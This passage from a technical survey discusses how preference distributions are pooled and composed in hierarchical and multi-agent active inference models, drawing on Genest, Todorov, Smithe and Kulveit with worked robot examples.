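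In 1984, Genest published several theorems about these requirements, which *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) summarises. Any rule that satisfies unanimity and marginalisation is a weighted average. Any rule that satisfies unanimity and external Bayesianity is a weighted geometric mean. No rule satisfies all four requirements. The characterisation of averaging needs at least three outcomes, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) states a further condition for the geometric mean: the combined value for each outcome may depend only on the probabilities that the parts give to that outcome. (Normalisation comes afterwards.)

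The plain product fails even unanimity, because it changes preferences that both parts share. If both parts have the preferences (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), their product gives room 1 a probability of 0.990. The combined agent therefore has stronger preferences than either part, just as if β had been doubled. The product also counts a shared change twice. Suppose cleaners are working in room 2, so the designer halves its weight. Starting from the parts' original preferences, multiplying first and then halving once gives room 2 a preference of 0.184, but halving in each part before multiplying gives 0.101.

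There is still a case for the product, because it satisfies another requirement, from Dietrich and List, that *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) describes. Under this requirement, a change to only one part's distribution has the same effect whether it is made before or after combining. Whether a designer should multiply or take a geometric mean thus depends on whether the parts' preferences reflect separate reasons or the same one.

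A combination rule can also create a dependence that neither part had. Suppose one part prefers each of two grippers raised with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and a second part prefers each lowered with probability 0.9, also independently. Averaging gives 0.41 to both raised and 0.41 to both lowered, so if one gripper is raised, the preferred probability that the other is raised is 0.82. Multiplying and normalizing gives every arrangement 0.25. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) reports that the product and the geometric mean both preserve independence when every part has it.

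#### Do the theorems apply to preferences?

The mathematics applies to any probability distributions, but the requirements come from work on belief, and some researchers doubt them even for beliefs. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, for the objection that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so it needn't behave as one person's beliefs should. This objection seems weaker for the levels of a single agent, because the agent has to act on the combined preferences.

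Marginalisation isn't obviously a virtue either. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* imagines someone who asks two professors where Richard Nixon lives and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, the questioner should probably give no weight to that professor's view on where Nixon lives. Reducing each professor's answers to the place of residence before combining them would hide the reason for discounting that view. Similarly, a lower level's detailed preferences may reveal a mistake that its preference between wings does not.

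Statisticians who join models with different priors on a shared variable have used external Bayesianity to argue for taking the geometric mean of those priors. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) explains that the argument doesn't apply when each model has its own data, because the models then have no common update.

For a hierarchy, the most useful reading of the impossibility theorem may be that dictatorship is acceptable. An upper level that sets the lower level's preferences is a dictatorship because the combined preferences copy those of one level. A committee of experts has good reason to avoid such a rule, but it satisfies the other three requirements and keeps the preferences coherent. A designer who wants both levels to influence the result has to accept that it will depend either on when the agent merges outcomes or on when it rules them out.

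#### Whether every part gains

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) take from active inference the idea that an agent is a distribution over outcomes. They pool these distributions to study the parts of a neural network. They say a part gains from joining a group if its expected log preference is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

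When the two parts prefer opposite ends of the building, the geometric mean lowers each one's expected log preference by about 2.0 nats. Reordering the same numbers gives preferences of (0.09, 0.90, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.90, 0.09), so the parts share a first choice and differ only about the second. Their geometric mean is then (0.031, 0.938, 0.031), and each part gains 0.040 nats because the combination puts more weight on the room they both prefer. Averaging gives (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and each part loses 0.088 nats.

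Lee and colleagues prove that averaging cannot make one part better off without making another worse off. The geometric mean has the same limitation when two parts have different preferences over only two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, the geometric mean can make every part better off, as in the example, but some sets of preferences are incompatible under any choice of weights.

If the designer splits a part into subparts whose weighted geometric mean is the original, replacing the part with its subparts leaves the overall combination unchanged. An agent can therefore combine preferences level by level or all at once with the same result. However, a part can gain from joining a group while one of its subparts loses, so agreement at an upper level doesn't show that the levels below are better off.

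### Whether rewards avoid these problems

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by giving each part a reward function, since rewards can always be added. The table compares rewards with preference distributions and plain lists of acceptable outcomes.

| Problem | Preference distributions | Lists of acceptable outcomes | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate goals omit how the parts are related | yes | yes | yes |
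| Goals for each pair have no joint version | yes | yes | a total always exists, but the conflict remains |
| Merging before combining changes the result | yes, for products and geometric means | yes, if the list keeps only what both parts accept | no, if the parts use the same forecast |

The level tray is a problem in every format. If each gripper had its own reward and the two were added together, the total for the two level positions would equal the total for the two tilted positions, because each gripper is raised once and lowered once in either pair. But a reward of 1 for matching and 0 otherwise gives totals of 2 and 0, so the designer needs a reward that depends on both grippers jointly.

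The kind of contradiction found between the carts can also arise without probabilities. Atserias and Kolaitis prove their theorem for many formats, including database relations, which only list the permitted combinations. In their smallest example, three lists agree wherever they overlap, but no combined list produces all three.

Rewards, by contrast, can be added even when the goals conflict. If the carts earn 1 for each pair in different lanes, every arrangement that separates two pairs earns the maximum of 2. Multiplying the pairwise preference distributions also gives a result, but when each pair should be apart with probability 0.9, the normalised product separates each pair with probability only 0.66. Neither calculation shows that the original goals were incompatible. Checking whether a joint distribution matches all the pairwise preferences reveals this, and for three carts the check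 means looking for eight non-negative numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations.

Dependence on the order of merging is the problem most specific to distributions. When rooms 1 and 2 are merged, their probabilities are added, whereas their rewards are averaged, weighted by how likely the robot is to be in each room. Two reward functions give the same result whether they are added before or after this averaging. But the averages depend on the robot's forecast, so the merged reward may be different for every policy.

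### Combining policies instead of preferences

Even when rewards can be added, the policies that maximise them can't necessarily be combined. Suppose one part gives the three rooms rewards of 10, 6 and 0, and another gives them 0, 6 and 10. The totals are 10, 12 and 10, so the middle room is best. Each part alone would send the robot to an end room, and no mixture of those two policies reaches the middle one. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) traces the difficulty to the step in which an optimal planner takes the maximum over actions, since the maximum of a sum is generally not the sum of the maxima.

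Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, found a class of problems in which optimal policies do combine. Each problem starts from passive dynamics, the way the system moves if the agent does nothing. The agent can choose any probabilities for its next state, as long as it doesn't use transitions that the passive dynamics rule out. Its total cost is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each choice from the passive dynamics, a cost for each state it passes through, and a final cost for the state where it stops.

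Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost from state x onwards. Todorov works with the desirability z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which satisfies

exp(q(x)) z(x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′),

where q is the cost of the current state and p is the passive dynamics. There is no maximum in this equation, and z enters it linearly. If a set of tasks have the same dynamics, the same state costs and the same stopping states, and differ only in their final costs fₖ, any weighted sum of their desirabilities solves the equation for a new task with the final cost

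f(x) = −ln Σ wₖ exp(−fₖ(x)).

The best policy for the new task is a mixture of the old policies. In each state, the weight of policy k is proportional to wₖzₖ(x), so a policy gets more weight in states where its own task is going well.

For example, a cart moves along a corridor with three cells and an exit at each end. Without control, it steps left or right with equal probability, and passing through a cell has no cost. Task 1 sets exp(−f) to 0.9 at the left exit and 0.1 at the right, and task 2 swaps these values. Weighting the tasks by 0.75 and 0.25 gives a new task with values of 0.7 at the left exit and 0.3 at the right.

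| Cell | Weight of task 1's policy | Probability of stepping left |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the left exit | 0.875 | 0.583 |
| Middle | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| Next to the right exit | 0.563 | 0.625 |

Solving the new task from scratch gives the same probabilities. A cart that starts in the middle leaves by the left exit with probability 0.7.

At β = 1, exp(−f) corresponds to an unnormalised preference distribution, so Todorov's rule amounts to averaging preferences rather than adding rewards. In a composite task, the agent therefore has to reach one goal or another, not compromise between them. In his preliminary model of arm movements, when he mixed the controllers for two distant targets, the hand went to one or the other depending on where it started, and could switch if something pushed it off course.

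The link with active inference is closest for the exact planner. If intermediate states have zero cost, the desirability of a state is the expected value of exp(−f) under the passive dynamics. The exact planner carries an effect back from outcomes in the same way. Its plan for an average of two preference distributions is likewise a mixture of its plans for each. An agent that minimises expected free energy uses the logarithm of C, so its plans don't combine this way in general.

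The component tasks have to be well chosen. Todorov also looked for a small set of building blocks that could approximate many tasks at once on a disk divided into 24,520 states. With 40 or 70 building blocks, he approximated the desirability well, but the approximation sometimes became negative near the edge of the disk, which left the cost there undefined.

Later researchers kept the linear equation and applied it to more problems. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) adds risk-sensitive agents and shows that their policies also combine. *Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) extends the rule to networks of agents. *Distributed Algorithms for Linearly-Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) uses the rule to combine controllers the agents have already learned into controllers for tasks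 with new final costs.

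## Composing agents that have preferences of their own

The levels of a hierarchical agent usually have one designer, who can give them preferences that agree. Separate agents already have their own preferences, and it isn't obvious that a larger system made from them has any.

Suppose two robots share a charger that can charge only one of them overnight. Robot 1 assigns a preferred probability of 0.9 to charging itself and 0.1 to robot 2 charging. Robot 2 has the reverse preferences. With equal weights, every pooling rule in the previous section gives each outcome a preferred probability of 0.5. But a designer who pools their preferences has already decided to treat the two robots as one agent.

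### An agent and its interface

*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) gives a general way to join agents. It starts from the interface, which lists what can pass between a system and its surroundings. In standard models, the interface consists of fixed sets of observations and actions. Smithe points out that this makes it hard to model someone who gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car, because the available actions change.

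In Smithe's version, the available actions can depend on the latest observation. The notation is a polynomial with one term for each observation, where the exponent gives the actions available after it. Suppose a robot can stay, leave or plug in when it reads "at the charger", but can only stay or leave when it reads "elsewhere". Its interface is

y³ + y².

The letter y is only a placeholder. In a standard model, both exponents would be 3, so the planner would have to evaluate plugging in even where there is no socket. Under Smithe's definition, a sequence of actions is a valid policy only if each action is available when it is due to be taken. A program can check this in advance, much as a compiler checks that code never adds a number to a word.

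A generative model is a system with such an interface. It produces observations, takes in actions and moves at random between hidden states. It can't run alone because something else must supply the actions. Smithe defines an agent as a generative model together with a controller, which has the opposite interface, taking in observations and producing actions. The controller's internal state is a belief about the model's hidden states. The controller has one function that updates this belief after each observation and another that chooses the action. With the controller attached, the agent can run its model forward to predict the future.

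This definition has no separate place for the preference distribution. C. Smithe says that active inference agents choose actions by minimising expected free energy, so their preferences are only implicit in the function that chooses the actions. If two controllers have different preference distributions but always choose the same actions, the definition treats them as identical.

### Agents that manage other agents

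Smithe's method can place two models side by side, but the combined model treats their next states as independent. For example, two robots might share one charger, and each might predict with probability 0.8 that it will be on the charger tonight. The combined model then gives a probability of 0.64 to both being on it, even though only one fits. Combining the models correctly requires representing that the robots share a charger.

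In Smithe's framework, a manager can do this. A manager is an agent with an inner interface that fits the agents below it and an outer interface that faces the rest of the world. Once the parts are connected, the manager and the two robots form a single agent, which another manager could then manage. They exchange four kinds of message:

| Sent by | Received by | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Robots' generative models | Actions |
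| Robots' generative models | Manager's generative model | Predicted observations |
| Manager | Robots' controllers | Observations |
| Robots' controllers | Manager's controller | Chosen actions |

The manager acts as the robots' environment by sending them observations to respond to, and none of these messages is a preference. The manager could settle the dispute by sending robot 2 the reading "charger occupied". Robot 2 would then go elsewhere, but its preference would still give charging a probability of 0.9.

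The pair now behaves as one agent whose policy is to let robot 1 charge. But Smithe's construction does not derive this policy from the robots' preferences, and it assigns the pair no preference distribution. A designer could just as well build a manager that favours robot 2, or one that leaves the charger empty.

Smithe also sketches how ordinary hierarchical models are a special case in which each level's output controls the level below. This unification is useful and explains how the parts connect, but it leaves open what preferences the whole system should have.

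An earlier talk, Smithe's *Compositional Active Inference* (2021), came closer to a preference for the whole. It treats preferences as strong initial beliefs and briefly describes how a body might take shape. Each part senses the concentration of a signalling molecule and has a strong belief about its own local arrangement. As the parts minimise free energy, they arrange themselves into a global pattern. Their local targets are compatible because they encode pieces of the same pattern, whereas the two robots' targets conflict because both robots can't be on the charger at once.

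### Replacing a distribution with a predicate

Smithe's 2024 paper also proposes writing goals as formal predicates, conditions that a system's behaviour can meet or fail to meet. A manager could then give lower agents a goal as a specification and leave them to work out how to meet it. The logic could include degrees of truth and statements about time.

Smithe only announces this part, defining the interfaces, agents and managers but describing the work as in progress and promising a full paper. The appendix explains that a logic of systems would need a collection of predicates for every system and a way to translate them when the systems are rewired. Its one concrete example attaches starting beliefs, rather than a goal, to a model.

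Even so, predicates would have two advantages in the robot example. "Robot 1 charges tonight" and "robot 2 charges tonight" cannot both be true, so a program could detect the conflict before either robot moved. The pooled preference of 0.5 for each robot doesn't reveal this conflict. Predicates can also describe a whole history, such as "each robot charges at least once every two nights", which the robots can easily satisfy by taking turns. A preference distribution that scores each night separately can't express this requirement, although a distribution over pairs of nights could.

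Predicates are also easier to move between levels. A predicate is an effect whose only values are 0 and 1, and an agent can carry an effect up through a model without a prior. Smithe values predicates mainly for safety. A designer could refuse to let an agent pursue a goal until someone had certified that pursuing it was safe within stated bounds.

The drawback of a plain predicate is that it doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Suppose the goal is a full battery by morning, and the robot has the preferences from the earlier battery example: 0.70 for "full", 0.25 for "half" and 0.05 for "empty".

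| Policy | Probability of meeting the goal | Risk under C |
|---|---|---|
| Full with probability 0.6, otherwise half | 0.6 | 0.096 |
| Full with probability 0.6, otherwise empty | 0.6 | 0.739 |

The predicate gives both policies the same score, but the preference distribution clearly favours the first. A designer could add a second predicate to rule out an empty battery, but would need a new one for every distinction that matters.

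Another difficulty is that few policies in a noisy world are certain to meet their goal, so a specification needs a threshold, such as a probability of at least 0.9. The guarantee is weaker for a group of agents than for each agent alone. If two robots each meet their own specification with probability 0.9, both succeed with probability 0.81 when their failures are independent, and with probability 0.8 when they never fail together. To guarantee 0.9 for the pair whatever the pattern of failures, the manager would have to require 0.95 from each.

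A designer also cannot simply turn the predicate back into a preference distribution. The obvious method gives equal probability to every outcome that satisfies the predicate and zero to the rest. Any policy with some chance of failure then has infinite risk, and a robot that could use either of two rooms would prefer to pick one at random rather than always go to the same one. Maximising the probability of satisfying the predicate would be simpler, but the agent would then no longer be minimising expected free energy.

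### Shared protentions

*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2023) uses the same polynomial interfaces to describe goals that several agents share. "Protention" is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's term for the way people implicitly anticipate what is about to happen. In the paper, protentions can be shared in more than one sense. Two agents might have matching protentions without meeting, or a protention might belong to a group as a whole.

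According to the paper, agents come to expect the same things partly by leaving visible cues for one another. For example, people taking a shortcut through a park wear a path that guides others along the same route. Someone who sees a person in a white coat near a hospital can guess that the person is a doctor and act accordingly. In the paper's account, agents can align this way if their goals and environments are already similar enough. The two robots' goals are opposed, so better cues might only help them compete for the charger more efficiently.

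In the formal part, each agent's model predicts its own actions, its companions' actions and how the environment will respond. The paper acknowledges that nothing in this setup makes the agents' predictions compatible. It therefore uses sheaves, mathematical structures for joining local pieces of data that agree where they overlap.

For example, suppose robot 1 has mapped rooms 1 and 2, and robot 2 has mapped rooms 2 and 3. If they make the same forecast for room 2, their maps fit together into a single model of all three rooms. If robot 1 expects "light" in room 2 with probability 0.9 and robot 2 expects it with probability 0.2, no single model matches both.

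If the agents' models can be glued together like this, the paper says that the agents inhabit a shared universe and, given appropriate generative models, may be said to share protentions. If not, the agents disagree somewhere. The paper points to existing methods for finding the obstruction and reaching a consensus, but leaves their application to active inference for future work. It does not prove that any group of agents meets this condition for sharing an anticipation.

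The condition also concerns agreement about the world, not about goals. The two robots could agree that there is one charger, that both will race for it and that each will win half the time. Their models would be fully compatible even though their preferences were opposed.

One fix would be to require the agents' preference distributions to agree as well. The two robots would then have no shared goal, because one gives robot 1 a preferred probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. That seems right in this case. In larger groups, however, agreement on every overlap would not be enough, since the three carts in the previous section met that condition and still had no joint preference.

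A consensus method could give the robots a shared preference by moving each robot's preference halfway towards the other's, to 0.5. This makes sense for forecasts, because each robot may have information the other lacks. For goals, the method produces agreement only by changing the robots' preferences.

### A whole of the same type as its parts

Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as a company made up of departments and employees. The post is an edited conversation with the language model Claude. It gives three requirements for the theory:

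- Wholes and parts should be the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent.
- The theory should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and wholes that gain agency at the expense of their parts.
- The objects should represent intentions. Kulveit thinks that Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant, describe actions better than they describe beliefs or goals.

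Kulveit compares the current study of hierarchical agency to the study of conflict before game theory, when military strategists, gamblers and board-game players each understood part of the subject but had no common mathematics. He hopes that a theory of hierarchical agency would clarify what it means to help a person whose own goals conflict. He hopes it would also apply to AI systems trained on several objectives, such as being helpful and being harmless. Ideally, the theory could also express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

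Active inference appeals to him because it represents almost everything as one type of object, roughly a belief. He would like to represent goals about other levels the same way, such as a company's goal that its employees become more loyal.

Smithe's managers meet the first requirement, since connecting agents to a manager gives another agent. They do less well on the other two, because the construction has no explicit place for the robots' conflicting preferences. Pooling also meets the first requirement, since it combines several distributions into one, but it fails the second because the pooled preference doesn't distinguish conflict from indifference. If two robots both want the charger, their pooled preference assigns 0.5 to each robot getting it, and the result is the same if neither robot cares who gets it.

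One reader of Kulveit's post argued that a collection of agents is a poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Another warned, by analogy with physics, that interactions at a small scale may not carry over to a large one, so a theory that uses the same rules at every level could be wrong. A third suggested that agency comes in degrees, with crowds and countries less agent-like than people. This reader also suggested that groups constantly form and dissolve, while game theory usually treats the players as fixed.

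The last objection applies to most models in this area, because the designer fixes the parts and their connections in advance. Smithe sketches "meta-agents", whose actions change a model's structure, and these might eventually be used to describe how a group forms. Meta-agents do not address the other two objections, which are about whether the same description is useful at every scale.

#### When a pair has a collective intention

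Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory test for when a group counts as an agent. In practice, he asks whether treating it as one helps predict what it does, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

A reviewer of the post offers a simple model with a sharper test, under which a decision shows intent if some belief and utility function would make it the only best choice. The test applies to a group by treating its members' choices as a single joint decision.

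In the reviewer's example, two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss, each can have an individual reason, such as a belief that the other player's choice will depend on their own. But nothing outside the pair is uncertain, so the expected utility of the joint toss is the average of the utilities of the four possible results. That average can't be higher than all four, so the pair has no collective intent. If each player chooses a fixed side, the pair passes the test for collective intent.

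This gives an odd result in the charger example, because the fairer arrangement counts against the pair being an agent. If the robots toss a coin each night to decide who charges, the pair shows no collective intent. If robot 1 always charges, the pair does show collective intent, although it looks just like robot 1's own goal.

A test based on expected free energy would allow the coin toss. If the pair has an even preference and can see who is charging, the toss scores 0, while letting either robot charge for certain scores 0.693. But unlike the reviewer's test, which excludes too much, this one excludes nothing, because an observer can choose a C that exactly matches whatever distribution of outcomes the pair produces. Any policy with a different distribution will then score worse.

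### Goals that bargain

One commenter on Kulveit's post prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical", because a hierarchy could have three layers that do three different things, whereas a coalition usually divides into smaller coalitions. On the coalitional view, an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent may consist of smaller subagents.

Advocates of this view think active inference has the right starting point. If we set information gain aside, its preference distributions include expected utility as a special case. But they think it lacks an account of strategy within an agent. Separate active inference agents can treat one another as rivals, whereas the goals within a single agent have no way to bargain with or resist one another. The theory can therefore represent a conflict between the two robots if they count as separate agents, but treats them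 as cooperating if they count as parts of one agent. A theory that applies at every level should not depend on that choice.

Expected utility theory also has difficulty with groups. John Harsanyi's theorem shows that, under fairly natural assumptions, a group that maximises expected utility must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. With equal weights, the group is indifferent to which robot charges, and with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it always chooses robot 1. Whatever the weights, it can never rank a coin toss above both certain outcomes.

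With a pooled preference distribution, a small change in the weights causes only a small change in each robot's share. For the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the geometric mean gives robot 1 a preferred probability of 0.61, so a group that minimises risk would most like a lottery that robot 1 wins 61% of the time.

The lottery is hard to enforce, however. Once robot 1 has won, robot 2 has an incentive to break the agreement. The pooled group would also want to toss the coin again, because a known result scores worse than a fresh toss. To keep the agreement, the group needs a commitment that the preference distribution doesn't contain.

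Pooling also rewards dishonesty. Suppose the designer has to ask each robot for its preferences, and robot 1 truthfully reports 0.9 for itself. The table shows the pooled preference for robot 2, whose true preference for itself is also 0.9.

| Robot 2 reports | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.999 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Robot 2 can never raise its share above 0.55 under the average, but under the geometric mean it can push its share arbitrarily close to 1 by claiming that the other outcome is nearly unacceptable. If both robots exaggerate equally, the result returns to 0.5, but their reports no longer show how strong their preferences are. The levels of a single designed agent may be unable to misreport their preferences, so exaggeration matters most for agents that can learn or choose what to report.

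Some procedures remove the incentive. In a random ballot, each robot names its favourite outcome and a lottery picks one ballot, so neither robot can gain by naming an outcome it likes less. If the night can be divided, one robot could split it into two shifts and let the other choose between them.

Advocates of the coalitional view would combine several such procedures within one agent. Subagents would trade on a prediction market to settle forecasts, bid in an auction to carry out plans, and vote on which outcomes are valuable. The vote could produce a distribution over outcomes, and the agent could score its plans by how far they diverge from it. In this account, the two robots do have a group preference, of 0.5 each, which comes from a procedure they have reason to follow.

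This remains a proposal. Its advocates conjecture, but have not proved, that agents bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like it. They also acknowledge that the random ballot has a weakness when voters can bargain with one another before the draw, because voters then do better by starting from extreme positions.

### Models of whole groups

Researchers usually simulate groups by putting several active inference agents together and observing what happens. In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) compared four kinds of agent. The simplest had no special social abilities, and the others had theory of mind (the ability to model what another agent believes), goal alignment, or both. Kaufmann and colleagues say that alignment arises from the agents' interactions, without incentives or beliefs imposed from above,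 but they supplied goal alignment as an ability in two of the four models. They also judged the group by its performance, and a group can perform well on a measure that researchers have chosen without having a preference for doing so.

*Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023) studies moving groups, such as schools of fish and flocks of birds. Its simulated animals act to reduce their prediction errors and have no explicit goals or rules of behaviour built in. The groups still stay together, circle and travel in a common direction. An observer might think a travelling group had a destination, although none of its members was given one.

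A less common approach treats the group as the agent. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) mentions an empirical study that maps a population of simple agents onto one group-level agent. It also describes a derivation by Heins and colleagues for the Ising model, a network of units called spins that point up or down and influence their neighbours. If each spin is an active inference agent, the network as a whole performs inference under a Boltzmann machine, a model that assigns a probability to every combination of spins.

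We can put the two robots into a network of this kind. Each votes on who charges, and would vote for itself 90% of the time if it ignored the other. When they influence each other, robot 1 votes for itself 98.5% of the time if robot 2 also votes for robot 1, but only 55% of the time if it doesn't. Robot 2 behaves the same way. If they take turns reconsidering their votes, the long-run frequencies are as follows.

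| Votes | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| Both for robot 1 | 31% |
| Both for robot 2 | 31% |
| Each for itself | 38% |
| Each for the other | 0.5% |

This is a joint distribution for the pair, and it follows from the robots' own tendencies and their influence on each other, so nobody had to choose a pooling rule. But it would be a mistake to read it as a preference. In the most common state, each robot votes for itself. If neither can charge until they agree, that reading would imply that the pair prefers a deadlock neither robot wants. The distribution describes what the pair does and the Boltzmann machine describes how it processes information, but neither is enough to identify a goal.

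*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* models a whole school of fish as having a belief about the direction in which its surroundings get darker. The paper hypothesises that the school infers this direction through its collective movement. A rule that combines the inferred direction with a tendency to keep going the same way predicts the school's heading. Another fitted relation connects these headings to how sensing performance depends on group size.

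If the hypothesis is right, a school can infer something as a unit, which would be evidence for a group-level belief. A group-level preference needs a different test. When every fish wants the same thing, researchers can't distinguish a preference fitted to the school from the preference of its members. A school whose members preferred different light levels would be more informative, because researchers could check whether it behaves like the average of its members, follows one faction or splits up.

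## Whether a preference distribution makes a system goal-directed

The robot's preference distribution, C, gives "light" a probability of 0.9, so it seems natural to say that the robot has the goal of finding light. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The robot has a preference distribution.
2. That distribution specifies what the robot is to bring about.
3. The robot acts so as to reduce the divergence between its predicted outcomes and C.

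Critics have disputed all three. Some think the preference distribution, C, is only a belief, and that a belief alone could not move a system to act. Others ask where C's content comes from. It is also hard to tell from a system's behaviour which preferences it is following.

### Beliefs, desires and the dark room

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. When there is a mismatch, a belief should change to fit the world, while the world should change to fit a desire. According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

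Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) asked in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* whether active inference is compatible with this theory. They discuss active inference as part of predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error. Many supporters of these theories say that prediction alone explains behavior and that the mind has no separate desires. On that view, C is the robot's belief that it will read "light".

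The best-known objection is the dark room problem. A creature that only wanted to reduce prediction error could enter a dark, silent room, predict darkness and always be right. *The Problems with Prediction* treats this as a cluster of related concerns, and the relevant one here is what would motivate the creature to leave.

Friston and colleagues replied in 2009 that hunger or thirst would soon make the room surprising, because an animal expects to be fed and hydrated.

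A preference distribution makes a system goal-directed only if the expectation persists despite contrary evidence. An ordinary forecast would change with experience, so after several hungry days an animal would expect hunger and stay where it was. Junker and colleagues call persistent expectations "optimistic priors". The mountain car in Friston's 2009 study had them because it learned to expect the successful route before it could act.

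Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that the known solutions to the dark room problem are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. He allows that the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

Junker and colleagues also report a later argument by Klein about learning. Suppose a person drinks because of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to survive long periods of thirst, or the person would stop expecting to drink. But it should change at once if the person learns that the water is contaminated. The prediction would therefore need exceptions for almost every situation the person might meet, whereas someone whose desires are separate from their predictions can stop wanting the water.

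Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that one state can't be both a belief and a desire. In the predictive account of movement, when a person reaches for a mug, the brain predicts that the hand is already there, and reflexes make the prediction true. To keep this false prediction, the brain has to give less weight to the evidence that the hand is still at the person's side. Yet people can watch their hand as it moves and correct it if something knocks it off course. Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, where people can crave a drug they don't expect to enjoy.

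Andy Clark defends the single-state view in *Beyond desire?* (2019), arguing that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which cause actions. As Junker and colleagues explain his account, an agent predicts what it would observe if it had already acted, and the precision of that prediction determines how strongly it motivates the agent.

This explains how a prediction could cause a movement, but it doesn't answer Yon and colleagues' objection. In their account, precision is zero-sum, so evidence can hardly correct a prediction that is precise enough to drive action. Something must also raise the precision of only the useful predictions. Junker and colleagues worry that explaining this step would reintroduce desire under another name.

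### Keeping preferences out of perception

Suppose that, in perception, the robot used its preference for the charging room as its prior belief about where it is. It then reads "dark", which has a probability of 0.1 in the charging room and 0.9 in the storeroom.

| Prior for the charging room | Belief that it is there after reading "dark" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no preference used) | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
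| 0.99 | 0.92 |

The robot with the strongest preference would be the least likely to move, because it would believe it had already arrived. Klein makes a similar point in a note, crediting Wolfgang Schwartz. He argues that if perception consisted of the brain's best predictions, and those predictions were also goals, people would act by hallucinating the goal, which he calls absurd.

Discrete active inference models avoid this by keeping C out of state inference. In Torresan and colleagues' equations, for example, C appears only in the risk term of expected free energy. The robot can therefore be 90% sure it is in the storeroom and still prefer "light".

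Junker and colleagues base their answer on this separation, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues that introduced expected free energy. They regard the result as a different theory from the one with optimistic priors. Their example is an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. They conclude that C functions as a desire because it guides the agent's choices and doesn't change with the agent's beliefs about the world.

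A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describes a preference for a course of action as simply a belief about what the agent expects to do. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, and that its direction of fit (whether it should match the world or the world should match it) depends on how the agent uses it. This seems right for the discrete models, where a surprising reading changes what the robot believes about the room but doesn't change its preference distribution, C.

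Preferences do affect some of the robot's beliefs. After reading "dark", the robot would expect "light" next with probability 0.34 if it acted only on its usual habit of staying. Its preference makes crossing more likely, which raises the forecast to 0.55. The higher forecast is justified because the robot really is more likely to cross. The learning rule Zaghw and colleagues described is more troubling, since an agent that uses it may partly reject accurate evidence that makes preferred outcomes look less likely.

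The separation also weakens if the agent learns C the same way it learns about the world. Sajid and colleagues' Pepper agents did this by counting what they encountered. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it likes spaghetti, regardless of how it tastes. It then orders more spaghetti, which strengthens the conclusion. The agent comes to like whatever it expects, so it would have trouble liking one dish while expecting another.

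According to Junker and colleagues, predictive processing can therefore either explain everything with beliefs and Bayesian updating, or allow preferences to change by a separate process and explain more of what people do. The second option gives up some of the simplicity that attracted people to the theory, but it makes the first premise much easier to defend.

#### Wishful thinking as evidence

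Brains may not separate preferences from beliefs as cleanly as these models do. Kulveit describes preferences as "fixed priors", though he considers the term unfortunate. A fixed prior about body temperature, for example, doesn't change when the body cools, so the body has to warm up instead.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan raises the direction-of-fit objection. Someone who predicts that they will see their hand holding a cup could reduce the error by looking at a photograph of this, but the prediction isn't supposed to make them do that. Kulveit replies that a still photograph wouldn't fit the rest of the person's model of the world. He admits that better illusions can work, as when people start to feel that a rubber hand is their own.

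Kulveit thinks the difference between perception and action lies mostly at the edge of the body. A muscle that couldn't contract would only sense its own position. If it can contract to match a prediction, the same signal produces an action. This explains how one kind of signal could serve both perception and action, but not why some predictions stay fixed while others are revised.

Kulveit also predicts that if brains handle wishes and forecasts with the same machinery, people should sometimes confuse them. Someone who hopes to see a friend in a crowd should be more likely to mistake a stranger for the friend. He suggests that this could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued. A robot whose C was fully separate from perception wouldn't make this mistake, so the size of the effect in people would be evidence of how separate their preferences are from their perception. But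 wishful thinking could have other causes, and Kulveit offers the idea as speculation.

### Where the content of C comes from

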